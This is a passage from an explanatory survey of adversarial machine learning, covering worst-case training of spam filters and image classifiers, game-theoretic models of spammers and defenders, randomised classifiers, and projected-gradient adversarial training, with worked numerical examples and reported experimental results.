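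The attacker's problem is now much easier than the knapsack problem of 2004. Every deletion uses up the same share of the budget, so the defender only has to sort the contributions. But training still contains a maximum inside a minimum. Globerson and Roweis removed it by first writing $s$ as

$$s=\max_{\alpha}\sum_j\alpha_jc_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_j\le1,\quad\sum_j\alpha_j=K,$$

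where $\alpha_j=1$ means that the attacker deletes feature $j$. Allowing fractions changes nothing, because the attacker can never do better than to delete the largest contributions whole. The problem is a linear program, and every linear program that has an optimum also has a dual, a mirror-image problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual is a minimisation:

$$s=\min_{z,v}\Big(Kz+\sum_jv_j\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z+v_j\ge c_j,\quad v_j\ge0 .$$

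The total counts $z$ once for each of the $K$ deletions, then adds $v_j$, the amount by which feature $j$'s contribution exceeds $z$, or zero if it doesn't. For the first message with $K=2$, setting $z=0.6$ makes $v_j$ equal to 0.3 for the first feature and 0 for the others. The total is then $2\times0.6+0.3=1.5$, the sum of the two largest contributions. Setting $z=1$ gives 2.0 and setting $z=0.2$ gives 1.6, both too high.

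Since every allowed $z$ and $v$ gives at least $s$, the defender can let the training procedure choose them together with the weights, and it will push them down to $s$ wherever that lowers the loss. The whole task becomes

$$\min_{w,\xi,z,v}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i\xi_i$$

subject to

$$\xi_i\ge1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+Kz_i+\sum_jv_{ij},\qquad z_i+v_{ij}\ge y_iw_jx_{ij},\qquad \xi_i,\,v_{ij}\ge0 .$$

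Here $\xi_i$ is the worst-case loss on message $i$, and $C$ sets how much the losses count relative to the penalty on large weights. The objective is quadratic and all the constraints are linear, so standard software finds the global optimum. But the program needs a variable for every feature of every message. With 1,000 messages and 1,000 words, that makes a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary SVM.

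Globerson and Roweis also considered a weaker attacker, who must delete the same $K$ features from every message. This version is harder to solve. When the attacker can choose different features for each message, the defender can sort each message's contributions separately. When the choice must be the same for all messages, the only evident method is to try every set of $K$ features, and with 57 features and $K=10$ there are about 43 billion sets.

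### Tests on digits and spam

Globerson and Roweis tested pairs of handwritten digits that an SVM found hard to tell apart, such as 4 and 9. They trained on 50 images of each digit, deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from 300 test images, and repeated this with 20 random samples. Errors rose with the number of deleted pixels for both methods, but more slowly for the classifier trained against deletion. The worst deletions work as an attack because they can make one digit resemble another. In one picture, a five looks much like a three after losing 50 well-chosen pixels.

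Globerson and Roweis picked the value of $K$ that worked best on 200 further images with the same number of deleted pixels as the test images. For distinguishing 4 from 7 with 50 random deletions, the best value was 25. A value below 50 makes sense because random deletions do less harm than chosen ones.

They ran the same test on two collections of email, with only 50 training messages. On Spambase, a public set of 4,601 messages described by 57 features, training against deletion gave fewer errors than the SVM even when they deleted no features. On 5,000 messages from one author's mailbox, it helped when they deleted up to about 20 features. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than calling every message legitimate.

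The two ran a larger test with Choon Hui Teo and Alex Smola in a chapter for *Dataset Shift* (2008), edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. They trained on 4,000 emails from one inbox and tested on 7,500 from three others. The SVM classified 77.20% correctly, and the classifier trained against the deletion of 14 words classified 86.63% correctly. Nobody had removed words from the test emails, so the result measures resistance to the differences between people's mailboxes and is little evidence of resistance to spammers who respond to a filter.

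With 206,908 distinct words, the quadratic program would have had over 800 million variables, so the four used an iterative method instead. In each round, the program sorts the contributions to find the worst version of every message under the current weights, then uses those versions to improve the weights. The method needed at most a few hundred rounds. Adversarial training for neural networks later alternated in the same way, with gradient steps instead of sorting.

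*Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007) showed that the method works for any permitted set, not only deletions, if the defender has a procedure for finding the worst edit in it. For a linear classifier, the loss on each fixed edit is a convex function of the weights, meaning that it never curves downward. The largest of several convex functions is also convex, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, a guarantee that neural networks lack.

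Teo and colleagues tried an attacker who can scale the counts of up to $K$ words. On the mail from the larger test, prepared differently, the SVM reached 74.75%, training against deletion 81.73%, and training against scaling 83.71%. The best scaling attacker could halve the counts of ten words or multiply them by up to eight. Scaling leaves a count of zero unchanged, so this attacker cannot insert a word that the message lacks. Lowd and Meek's spammers got through by inserting such words.

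Their formula allows different penalties for different errors, and even for different edits. A defender might, for example, set a lower penalty for mislabelling a badly overexposed photograph. In the experiments, however, they gave a blocked legitimate message and a missed spam the same penalty, whereas the 2004 filter had separate penalties for false alarms.

### Features that are harder to delete

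Limiting only the number of deletions treats all features alike. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) instead gives each feature $j$ a value $v_j$ and lets the attacker delete any set of features whose total value is at most a budget $N$. This resembles the 2004 spammer's limit on the cost of an edit, but here the values mainly represent how informative each feature is to the defender, and the attacker uses the budget to do as much damage as possible.

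Dekel and Shamir also replaced the SVM's penalty on squared weights with a cap on each individual weight, so that no single feature could dominate. They demonstrated the effect on 1,000 artificial examples with 20 ordinary features, where 20% of the labels were wrong. They then added two exact copies of the label as features, gave each a value of 10, and set the budget to 20, enough to delete both. With one copy deleted from the test data, neither their classifier nor an SVM made any mistakes. With both deleted, the SVM got 47.7% wrong, hardly better than guessing, because it had put nearly all its weight on the copies. Their classifier got 22% wrong, close to the 20% that the wrong labels made unavoidable.

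On real data, the benefit depends on how many features carry overlapping information. In a longer paper of the same title, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) compared the capped classifier with the method of Teo and colleagues. The two did about equally well on spam and medical data, but the capped classifier did clearly better on handwritten digits, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and one can substitute for another.

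The digit result depends on a favourable assumption that attacking the most informative pixels uses up the most budget. Dekel and colleagues set the values from the data to make this so. When every pixel was assigned the same value, even a small budget let the attacker ruin all the classifiers, including theirs. They argue that a designer could protect important pixels with a more reliable sensor. That is plausible for a camera, but a word that is informative to a spam filter is no harder for a spammer to delete.

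### Edits that no spammer would want

The main argument for training against the worst case is that the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's goal. If the real edit lies in the permitted set, the loss on it cannot exceed the maximum loss that the defender has minimised. This holds whether the edit comes from an attacker who wants money, an attacker who misjudges the filter, or a broken camera. The 2008 chapter concedes that real spammers may know less about the filter than the attacker it describes, but a classifier that withstands the stronger attacker also withstands the weaker one. The guarantee covers only the training messages, though Dekel and Shamir prove a bound on errors for new messages from the same source.

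Brückner and Scheffer's objection to minimax applies here, however, since the defender also prepares for edits that nobody would make. Deleting the fourteen words that most strongly indicate spam may well remove the sales pitch, leaving the spammer nothing to gain from delivery. Globerson and Roweis also apply the worst deletions to legitimate mail, which spammers cannot edit. Every such precaution restricts the choice of weights and can reduce accuracy on ordinary messages.

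Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012), in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, measured this cost with two attackers who can change only malicious examples. The *free-range* attacker may move every feature up to a fraction $C_f$ of the way to the end of its range, in either direction. The *restrained* attacker may only move each feature $x_j$ towards a target $x^t_j$ typical of legitimate examples, and at most this fraction of the way:

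$$C_\xi\left(1-C_\delta\,\frac{|x^t_j-x_j|}{|x_j|+|x^t_j|}\right).$$

The constants $C_\xi$ and $C_\delta$ lie between 0 and 1. Suppose both are 1 and a word occurs once in a spam message. The attacker may move the count at most halfway to a target of three occurrences, but only a fifth of the way to a target of nine. Zhou and colleagues reason that with a larger change, the attacker loses more of what made the message worth sending. For instance, a thief with a stolen credit card can imitate the owner's normal purchases, but then has to accept smaller sums.

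They trained an SVM against each attacker and tested it on Spambase and on a collection of spam and legitimate web pages. In the test attack, they moved each spam example part of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. The table gives percentage accuracy without an attack and with spam moved halfway.

| Training | Email, no attack | Email, halfway | Web pages, no attack | Web pages, halfway |
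|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVM | 88.1 | 74.2 | 87.4 | 64.4 |
| Free-range, $C_f=0.1$ | 88.2 | 81.7 | 81.4 | 72.7 |
| Free-range, $C_f=0.5$ | 87.0 | 83.6 | 68.4 | 61.7 |
| Free-range, $C_f=0.9$ | 82.4 | 81.5 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Restrained, middle setting | 87.4 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 77.2 |

On email, training against a free-range attacker lowers accuracy only slightly unless the defender assumes an extreme one. On web pages, where spam and legitimate examples lie closer together, accuracy falls to 60.6% however strong the attack, presumably because the classifier gives every page the same label. Training against the restrained attacker gave the best results under attack in both collections. It did lower accuracy on unaltered web pages, where a plain SVM in the same series of runs scored 87.1%, against 85.5% at the middle setting and 82.2% at the most cautious one. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues'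 claim that such training does no harm when there is no attack.

One reply to the objection is to choose $K$ by testing on separate messages, as the 2008 chapter recommends. The defender then ends up with $K=0$, an ordinary SVM, if no precaution improves the results. This works well for dead pixels and changing topics. Against an attacker, though, it tunes the filter to the edits already present in those messages, and a spammer may start deleting words only once the new filter is in place. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing against attacks that experts in the field consider likely, which brings back some of the guesswork about the attacker.

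They also answer the objection by shrinking the permitted set. Their restrained attacker has no payoff function, but the limit on movement substitutes for one by ruling out edits that the attacker would lose too much by making. The defender still has to judge what the attacker values, and uses that judgement to choose the set's boundary. Within the boundary, the attacker still picks the edit that raises the defender's loss most, even when a real spammer would profit more from a different one.

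## Attacker's goals and order of play

Min-max training, the 2004 method, and methods that look for a Nash or a Stackelberg equilibrium all anticipate the attacker. They can produce different filters for the same problem because they make different assumptions about what the attacker wants and what each side knows when it moves.

### Two filters and two edits

Suppose the defender can install filter A or filter B, and the attacker can make one of two edits to a spam message. Edit 1 adds innocent words and keeps the sales pitch. Edit 2 cuts most of the pitch, so it earns the attacker little even if it gets much more spam delivered.

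| | Edit 1 | Edit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | defender loses 2, attacker gains 3 | defender loses 10, attacker gains 1 |
| Filter B | defender loses 5, attacker gains 2 | defender loses 4, attacker gains 1 |

A minimax defender looks only at the losses. The worst possible loss is 10 with A and 5 with B, so this defender installs B.

A Stackelberg defender also considers the attacker's gains. The attacker gains more from edit 1 against either filter, so the defender can expect to lose 2 with filter A and 5 with filter B, and therefore installs A.

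Filter A and edit 1 also form the only Nash equilibrium. Switching to edit 2 would reduce the attacker's gain from 3 to 1, and switching to filter B would raise the defender's loss from 2 to 5.

The 2004 method starts from the filter already in use. If that filter is B, the attacker's best response is edit 1, and the best filter against edit 1 is A. The defender installs A without considering how the attacker would respond to it. This does no harm here, because the attacker would make edit 1 again.

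Suppose the defender has misjudged the attacker, and edit 2 is worth 4 to the attacker against A, perhaps because a client pays for every delivered message. A defender who installed A now loses 10. A Stackelberg defender who knew the true gains would choose B and lose 5. The 2004 method would still lead from B to A, since the attacker's best response to B has not changed. The game also no longer has a Nash equilibrium with a single filter and a single edit, because the attacker answers A with edit 2, the defender answers edit 2 with B, the attacker answers B with edit 1, and the defender answers edit 1 with A.

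Choosing B for safety therefore leaves the defender 3 worse off if the original estimate of the gains was right, and 5 better off if it was wrong. A is the better choice on average as long as the chance that the estimate is wrong is below 3 in 8.

### The Stackelberg prediction game

In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer turned the Stackelberg idea into a method for training spam filters. The defender picks the weights $w$ of a linear filter, which blocks a message if its score $w\cdot x$ is positive. The attacker then replaces each training message $x_i$ with an edited version $x_i'$. If all $n$ messages count equally, the defender solves

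$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_i\ell_D(w\cdot x_i',y_i)+\frac{\rho_D}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where the edited messages are the solution to the attacker's own problem for that $w$:

$$\min_{x_1',\dots,x_n'}\ \frac1n\sum_i\Big[\ell_A(w\cdot x_i',y_i)+\frac{\rho_A}{2}\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $\ell_D$ and $\ell_A$ are the losses of the defender and attacker, $\rho_D$ sets the penalty on large model weights, and $\rho_A$ sets the penalty on editing messages. The method also allows some messages to count more than others, so a defender could treat blocking a business letter as a worse error than missing a spam message. Brückner and Scheffer weighted all messages equally in their tests because they had no information about how much each error would matter in practice.

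Brückner and Scheffer avoid solving the attacker's problem afresh for every candidate $w$ by using the fact that the attacker's loss depends on a message only through its score. The cheapest way to change the score is to move the message directly along $w$. If $s_i$ is the original score, the new score $s_i'$ satisfies

$$s_i'=s_i-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'(s_i'),$$

where $\ell_A'$ is the slope of the attacker's loss. One equation per message thus replaces the inner problem, and standard software can search for the weights and the new scores together, although it may stop at a filter that is only locally best. This shortcut requires a smooth, convex $\ell_A$, which ensures that the attacker has a single best response. It also requires an attacker who can move a message anywhere in the feature space, even to a point where it contains a third of a word.

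Brückner and Scheffer tried three versions of the attacker, including a linear one and a logistic one. The linear attacker has $\ell_A(s)=s$ and gains equally from each reduction in score, so it lowers every message's score by the same amount. The logistic attacker has $\ell_A(s)=\log(1+e^s)$, which flattens out once the score is well below zero, so it has little reason to edit a message that would get through anyway. If $\lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_A$ is 2, for example, the linear attacker lowers every score by 2, while the logistic attacker lowers a spam message's score from 3 to about 1.4 but a legitimate message's score only from −3 to about −3.1.

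The worst-case attacker has $\ell_A=-\ell_D$. In general, the defender finds the attacker's response using one loss and evaluates it using another. When the losses are exact opposites, the attacker chooses the edit that maximises the defender's loss minus a penalty for editing. Brückner and Scheffer replace this penalty with a limit on the size of each edit. The attacker then maximises $\ell_D$ within that limit, so the two-level problem reduces to worst-case training over a permitted set. With the hinge loss, this is the method of Teo and colleagues. The shortcut with one equation per message does not work here, because $-\ell_D$ is not convex when $\ell_D$ is a curved convex loss.

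### Tests on later mail

Brückner and Scheffer tested these filters on four collections of emails: 169,612 from a service provider, 128,117 from mailing lists and a spam trap, 108,178 from their own mailboxes, and 75,496 from a 2007 public test set. They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages for training from the oldest 4,000 in each collection, and repeated this 20 times. They divided the rest of each collection into 20 consecutive periods, 80 in all. In each period they compared the filters on the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. They counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant.

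The filter trained against the logistic attacker beat the one trained against the worst-case attacker 48 times and lost 9 times. It beat a plain SVM 69 times and lost 6 times. This suggests that giving the attacker a separate goal helps, but the choice of permitted set also matters. The filter trained against the worst-case word-scaling attacker of Teo and colleagues lost to the logistic version by only 30 to 18, and beat the other worst-case filter by 39 to 10.

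The order of play made less difference. Against a filter trained for a Nash equilibrium, the logistic Stackelberg filter won 16 times and lost 14. The test could hardly have shown an advantage for either, because the spammers had never seen these filters, and later mail reflects how spam changed over the years, not how spammers would respond to a particular filter. On the 2007 test set, which covers only about three months, most methods performed about equally well. On the provider's mail, the advantage over plain filters also shrank as the training sets grew.

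Brückner and Scheffer also counted the logistic attacker's edits. With the lowest editing penalty they tried, this attacker added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and removed 17.6, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 for each legitimate message. With a penalty 16 times higher, it still added 7.1 words to spam and removed 8.7, while legitimate mail stayed the same. The attacker in this model represents all senders and may edit any message, but has little to gain from editing legitimate mail. The attacker of Globerson and Roweis, by contrast, edits both kinds alike.

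### When neither side sees the other's move

If spammers cannot probe a filter before they write their messages, a Nash equilibrium may describe the situation better. But the defender can rely on it only if there is exactly one equilibrium. If there are several, and each side plays its part in a different one, both can do arbitrarily badly.

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, gave conditions for a unique equilibrium. Christian Kanzow found a flaw in the proof in 2010, and the three published corrected conditions in their joint paper of 2012. An equilibrium exists if both losses are smooth and convex, large weights and large edits carry suitable penalties, and there are outer limits on both. It is unique if, in addition, the two losses curve equally at every score and the penalties are high enough. With equally weighted messages and the squared penalties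 above, the requirement is

$$\rho_D\,\rho_A>\tau^2,$$

where $\tau$ is half the largest possible size of $\ell_D'+\ell_A'$, the sum of the two slopes. For spam the slopes have opposite signs, because the defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one. For legitimate mail both sides want a low score, so the slopes add up. With logistic losses $\tau$ is always below 1, so it is enough that $\rho_D\rho_A$ is at least 1. In other words, the defender can allow larger weights only if editing costs the attacker more.

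Brückner and colleagues checked this by starting the search from different random points. All runs reached the same equilibrium when $\rho_D\rho_A$ met the requirement or fell short of it by a factor of up to 4. When it fell further short, some runs did not converge or reached different equilibria.

The experiments also included simulated senders who play the equilibrium. On the provider's mail, an ordinary logistic filter had an F-measure of 0.957 when the senders changed nothing and 0.912 when they played the equilibrium. The Nash version scored 0.924 and 0.925, so it was 0.033 worse without an attack and 0.013 better with one. On the mailing-list collection, it was only 0.003 worse without an attack and 0.018 better with one.

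To use either kind of equilibrium, the defender needs a value for $\rho_A$, which sets how heavily editing counts against the attacker. Brückner and colleagues tried to find one by testing filters on mail slightly newer than the training messages. The value made almost no difference on that mail, although it mattered for mail that arrived much later. They concluded that $\rho_A$ is difficult to estimate without further knowledge of the attacker. The same kind of uncertainty made filter A risky in the two-filter example.

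Their conditions apply to filters of one fixed form. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio let the defender use any classification rule. Their attacker chooses a pattern of behaviour, receives a reward for it even if caught, and incurs a fixed penalty if caught. For instance, the owner of a malicious app may earn money before the app store removes it. The defender loses what the attacker gains and is also penalized for false alarms.

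Dritsoula and colleagues find that at equilibrium the defender must choose randomly among rules that raise the alarm when the attacker's reward would exceed some threshold. If the threshold were fixed, the attacker could stay just below it. The attacker imitates normal users, but only in the patterns with the highest rewards. They also show that the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, even though the payoffs don't sum to zero. The penalty for false alarms depends only on the defender's rule, so subtracting it from the defender's payoff doesn't change which pattern is best for the attacker. A defender can therefore explicitly penalise false alarms and still use minimax reasoning, provided that the defender's other losses equal the attacker's gains.

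Strategic classification, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues formulated as a Stackelberg game in 2016, kept the attacker's utility separate from the learner's objective. A loan applicant weighs the value of the loan against the cost of changing their features and doesn't care about the bank's error rate.

### When raising the loss does not cause an error

Adversarial training of neural networks is usually set up as a zero-sum game in which the attacker maximises and the defender minimises the same loss. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this is a mistake even if the attacker only wants to cause errors.

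A neural network that classifies images computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The error on an image is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, so a slight change in the weights usually leaves the error unchanged, and its gradient is useless for training. Defenders therefore train on a smooth substitute, usually the *cross-entropy*, which is $-\log p$ if the network gives the correct class a probability of $p$. With suitable scaling, the cross-entropy is never smaller than the error, so a defender who makes it small also makes the error small. But an attacker can make the cross-entropy large without causing an error.

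Robey and colleagues give an example, shown here with ten classes. One edit gives the correct class a probability of 11%, a rival 9% and the other eight 10% each. The network still predicts the correct class, but the loss is high, at about 2.2. Another edit gives the correct class 49% and the rival 51%, so the network is wrong, but the loss is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises the loss therefore picks the first edit, which doesn't cause a misclassification.

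Robey and colleagues therefore let the attacker solve

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ \max_{j\neq y}\ \big[f_j(x')-f_y(x')\big],$$

where $f_j$ is the score of class $j$ and $y$ is the correct class. The difference is positive exactly when some wrong class has overtaken the correct one. The attacker runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the most successful result, while the defender still minimises the cross-entropy on the edited images.

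This game is non-zero-sum in a weaker sense than the spam games. The attacker still wants the errors that the defender wants to avoid, and they differ only in the functions they use to pursue these aims. The attacker earns no profits and faces no penalty for edits. Some methods for language models, however, do give the attacker and defender separate rewards.

Robey and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an attacker who could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. They compared it with training on projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps to raise the loss. The PGD-trained network classified 46.7% of attacked test images correctly at its best, but only 39.9% by the end of training. The network trained with separate objectives went from 45.7% to 45.4%. The new method prevented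 the decline, but a defender can also avoid it by keeping the best version of the network instead of the last. When Robey and colleagues compared the best versions under a stronger attack, both networks scored about 44%.

The new objective proved more useful for measuring robustness. On nine published networks, a 30-step attack using it gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that takes far more steps.

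### Choosing a classifier at random

A minimax defender in the two-filter example can do better than always using B by using A for one message in nine, chosen at random. The average loss is then about 4.7 whichever edit the attacker makes, compared with a worst case of 5 for B alone. This works only if the attacker must choose the edit without knowing which filter will receive it.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued that the same is true of classifiers in general. Their game has two classes, and the attacker can move each input a short distance but incurs a small penalty for doing so. They prove that no single classifier and single attack form a Nash equilibrium. The attacker's best response is to move only the inputs near the boundary between the classes, and only as far as necessary to change the decision.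 Positive inputs in the strip just inside the positive region therefore leave it, and any inputs then in that strip are negative. The defender's best response is to relabel the strip as negative, which moves the boundary and gives the attacker a reason to change the attack.

The proof depends on the penalty. Without it, an attacker loses nothing by pushing every input towards the boundary, including those that cannot cross it, and the game can then have an equilibrium.

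Pinot and colleagues also prove that a mixture can beat any single classifier in the worst case. They combine a classifier with a second one, trained as the best response to the attack on the first, so that an edit that fools one tends to fail against the other. In a small example with points in a plane, the attacker can cause 8 errors against the original classifier and 7 after adversarial training. Against an even mixture, 2 of the original 8 attacks always succeed, the other 6 succeed half the time, and 3 new attacks succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5 errors.

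On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network was mixed with a second network trained on images altered to fool the first. The mixture classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On unaltered images, the mixture scored 80% and adversarial training alone scored 83%.

It was still an open question whether an equilibrium exists when both sides randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) showed that there are always approximate equilibria, in which neither side can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its strategy.

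The practical results did not hold up as well. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the usual test attack could miss edits that fool a mixture. Under an attack designed for mixtures, Pinot and colleagues' defence did worse than a single adversarially trained network.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which the attacker can make each classifier fail. Let $r$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either of them, but not both with the same edit. Mixing reduces the error rate under attack if and only if

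$$r>|\eta_1-\eta_2|.$$

The best mixture then uses each classifier half the time and has an error rate of $(\eta_1+\eta_2-r)/2$. Otherwise the defender should always use the better one. (The best mixture of filters A and B was uneven because their losses differ in size, whereas every error here counts the same.)

If the attacker can defeat one classifier on 50% of inputs and the other on 60%, and $r$ is 30%, an even mixture lowers the error rate to 40%. If $r is only 5%, the mixture's error rate is 52.5%, which is worse than the better classifier's 50%. In practice $r$ tends to be small, because an edit that fools one network often fools another. The attacker could also always defeat the second network in the defence of Pinot and colleagues, so $\eta_2$ was 1, much higher than $\eta_1$.

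This does not refute their theorem, which assumes that the second classifier is an exact best response and that the attacker is penalized for edits. A network trained on attacked images only approximates such a response. Dbouk and Shanbhag also developed a way to train mixtures that do satisfy their condition. These were about as robust as adversarially trained networks and conventional ensembles, but needed much less computation because only one network processes each input.

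*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) described the findings on randomised classifiers as conflicting. Much of the theory had also covered only two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) concluded that randomisation can be crucial to robustness when there are more than two.

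## Inner maximisation in neural networks

With a linear classifier, the defender can find the worst edit in a permitted set by sorting contributions or adding up weights. These shortcuts don't work for neural networks, so the defender has to search for a damaging edit. Training on that edit helps only if the search doesn't overlook much worse ones.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as

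$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $x$ for an input such as a photograph, and $y$ for its correct class. $\mathcal D$ is the distribution that inputs come from, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over it. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from the permitted set $S$, and $L$ is the loss, usually the cross-entropy. The maximum inside the brackets is the *inner maximisation*, which amounts to attacking the network, and the minimum outside is training. In practice the defender averages over training images, which gives the same sum of worst-case losses that Teo and colleagues minimised for linear classifiers in 2007.

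Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each value in an image by at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The allowed changes form the box used by El Ghaoui and colleagues, with all sides equal. For CIFAR-10 photographs, $\varepsilon$ was 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

As with linear classifiers, a small enough worst-case loss rules out every permitted attack, but only if it is the true maximum. If the defender's search finds a loss of 0.1 and the true maximum is 3, the low result doesn't show that the network is robust.

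### The exact answer for a linear model

Suppose a linear classifier has weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and gets an input right by a margin of 1.2. If an attacker may shift each feature by up to 0.3, the worst case lowers the margin by

$$\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|=0.3\times(2+1+0.5)=1.05,$$

which leaves 0.15. The classifier is still right, but its logistic loss has risen from 0.26 to 0.62, and any $\varepsilon$ above about 0.34 would cause an error.

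Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this worst case directly into the training loss for logistic regression. With $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$ and a constant $b$, the loss on one example becomes

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_j|w_j|-y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big).$$

(The version printed in the paper multiplies the first term by $y$ as well, which is right only when $y=+1$.)

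The formula resembles a common penalty on the sum of absolute weights, but here the penalty sits inside the loss, so unlike an ordinary penalty, it fades once the classifier has a comfortable margin. This difference mattered on MNIST, where Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from training a network against changes of 0.25. When they instead used the ordinary penalty on the network's first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the network still got over 5% of its training images wrong.

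The sum over weights also explains why changes too small to see can have a large effect. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker shifts every value by 8/255, the score moves by 0.96. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the error rate of a logistic regression model for telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when the attacker could shift each pixel by 0.25.

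Training with random noise protects a network much less than training on attacked examples. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, and one trained with random shifts of ±0.25 still misclassified 86.2%. Training on attacked digits reduced this to 17.9%.

### One step or many

That last network was trained with the *fast gradient sign method*, which applies the linear solution to a nonlinear model:

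$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original input, and moves every feature the full distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For logistic regression this is the exact worst case. In a neural network the gradient can change along the way, because many networks use units that compute $\max(0,\cdot)$ of a weighted sum and so output zero until that sum becomes positive.

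A small made-up example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an input has two features, $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, and changing the features by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ raises the loss by

$$\delta_1+0.2\,\delta_2-0.6\max(0,\ \delta_1+\delta_2-0.25).$$

The last term behaves like a hidden unit that switches on when the two changes add up to more than 0.25. The unit is off at the start, and raising either feature raises the loss, so the one-step attack adds 0.3 to both. The loss rises by only 0.15 because the changes now add up to 0.6, which switches the unit on.

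Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any feature that has left the permitted set back to the nearest permitted value. The method is called descent because increasing the loss is the same as descending its negative. With $\alpha=0.1$, the attack proceeds as follows.

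| Step | $\delta_1$ | $\delta_2$ | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.3 (back from 0.4) | 0 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.3 (back from 0.4) | −0.1 | 0.28 |

After the second step the hidden unit is on, so the attack reverses direction on the second feature. From the fifth step it alternates between the last two rows. The true maximum is 0.29, at $\delta_2=-0.05$, which the attack misses because it moves in steps of 0.1.

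In a real network PGD might also climb a minor peak and miss a much higher one elsewhere in the box. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each image they tested. The runs ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points in the box, but the peaks had similar heights and none was far higher than the rest. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find much higher peaks than PGD does. They conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist, and compared their position to that of cryptographers, who assume that an attacker has limited computing power.

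The 2004 defender could use dynamic programming to find the attacker's best edit to a spam message, apart from rounding. PGD gives only evidence that more searching of the same kind finds little more. On one of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks, PGD badly overestimated resistance to a different kind of permitted change, probably because training had masked the network's gradients.

Another approach is to change the inner problem into one that is easy to solve. *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (2019) replaces the box with a finite list of candidate changes and lets the attacker spread probability over them. The expected loss is then linear in the probabilities, so there are no minor peaks to get stuck on, and putting all the probability on the worst candidate is always optimal for the attacker. Globerson and Roweis had used the same method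 when they allowed fractional deletions. In the 2019 experiments, the resulting networks did about as well as the best existing methods, and in some cases up to 15% better. But the list only approximates the box and may omit a more damaging change.

### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training with PGD repeats these steps many thousands of times:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Move each image to a random point in its box, then run PGD against the current network.
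3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the parameters $\theta$.
4. Shift $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers this loss, and discard the attacked images.

Each PGD step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so training with $k$ of them takes $k+1$ times as long. Mądry and colleagues used seven on CIFAR-10, which made training eight times slower.

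The third step treats the attacked images as fixed, although the attacker would choose different ones if $\theta$ changed. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that their own method also did not let the model anticipate the attacker's reaction. They tried attacks that respond smoothly to the parameters, so that training could take the reaction into account, but these helped less.

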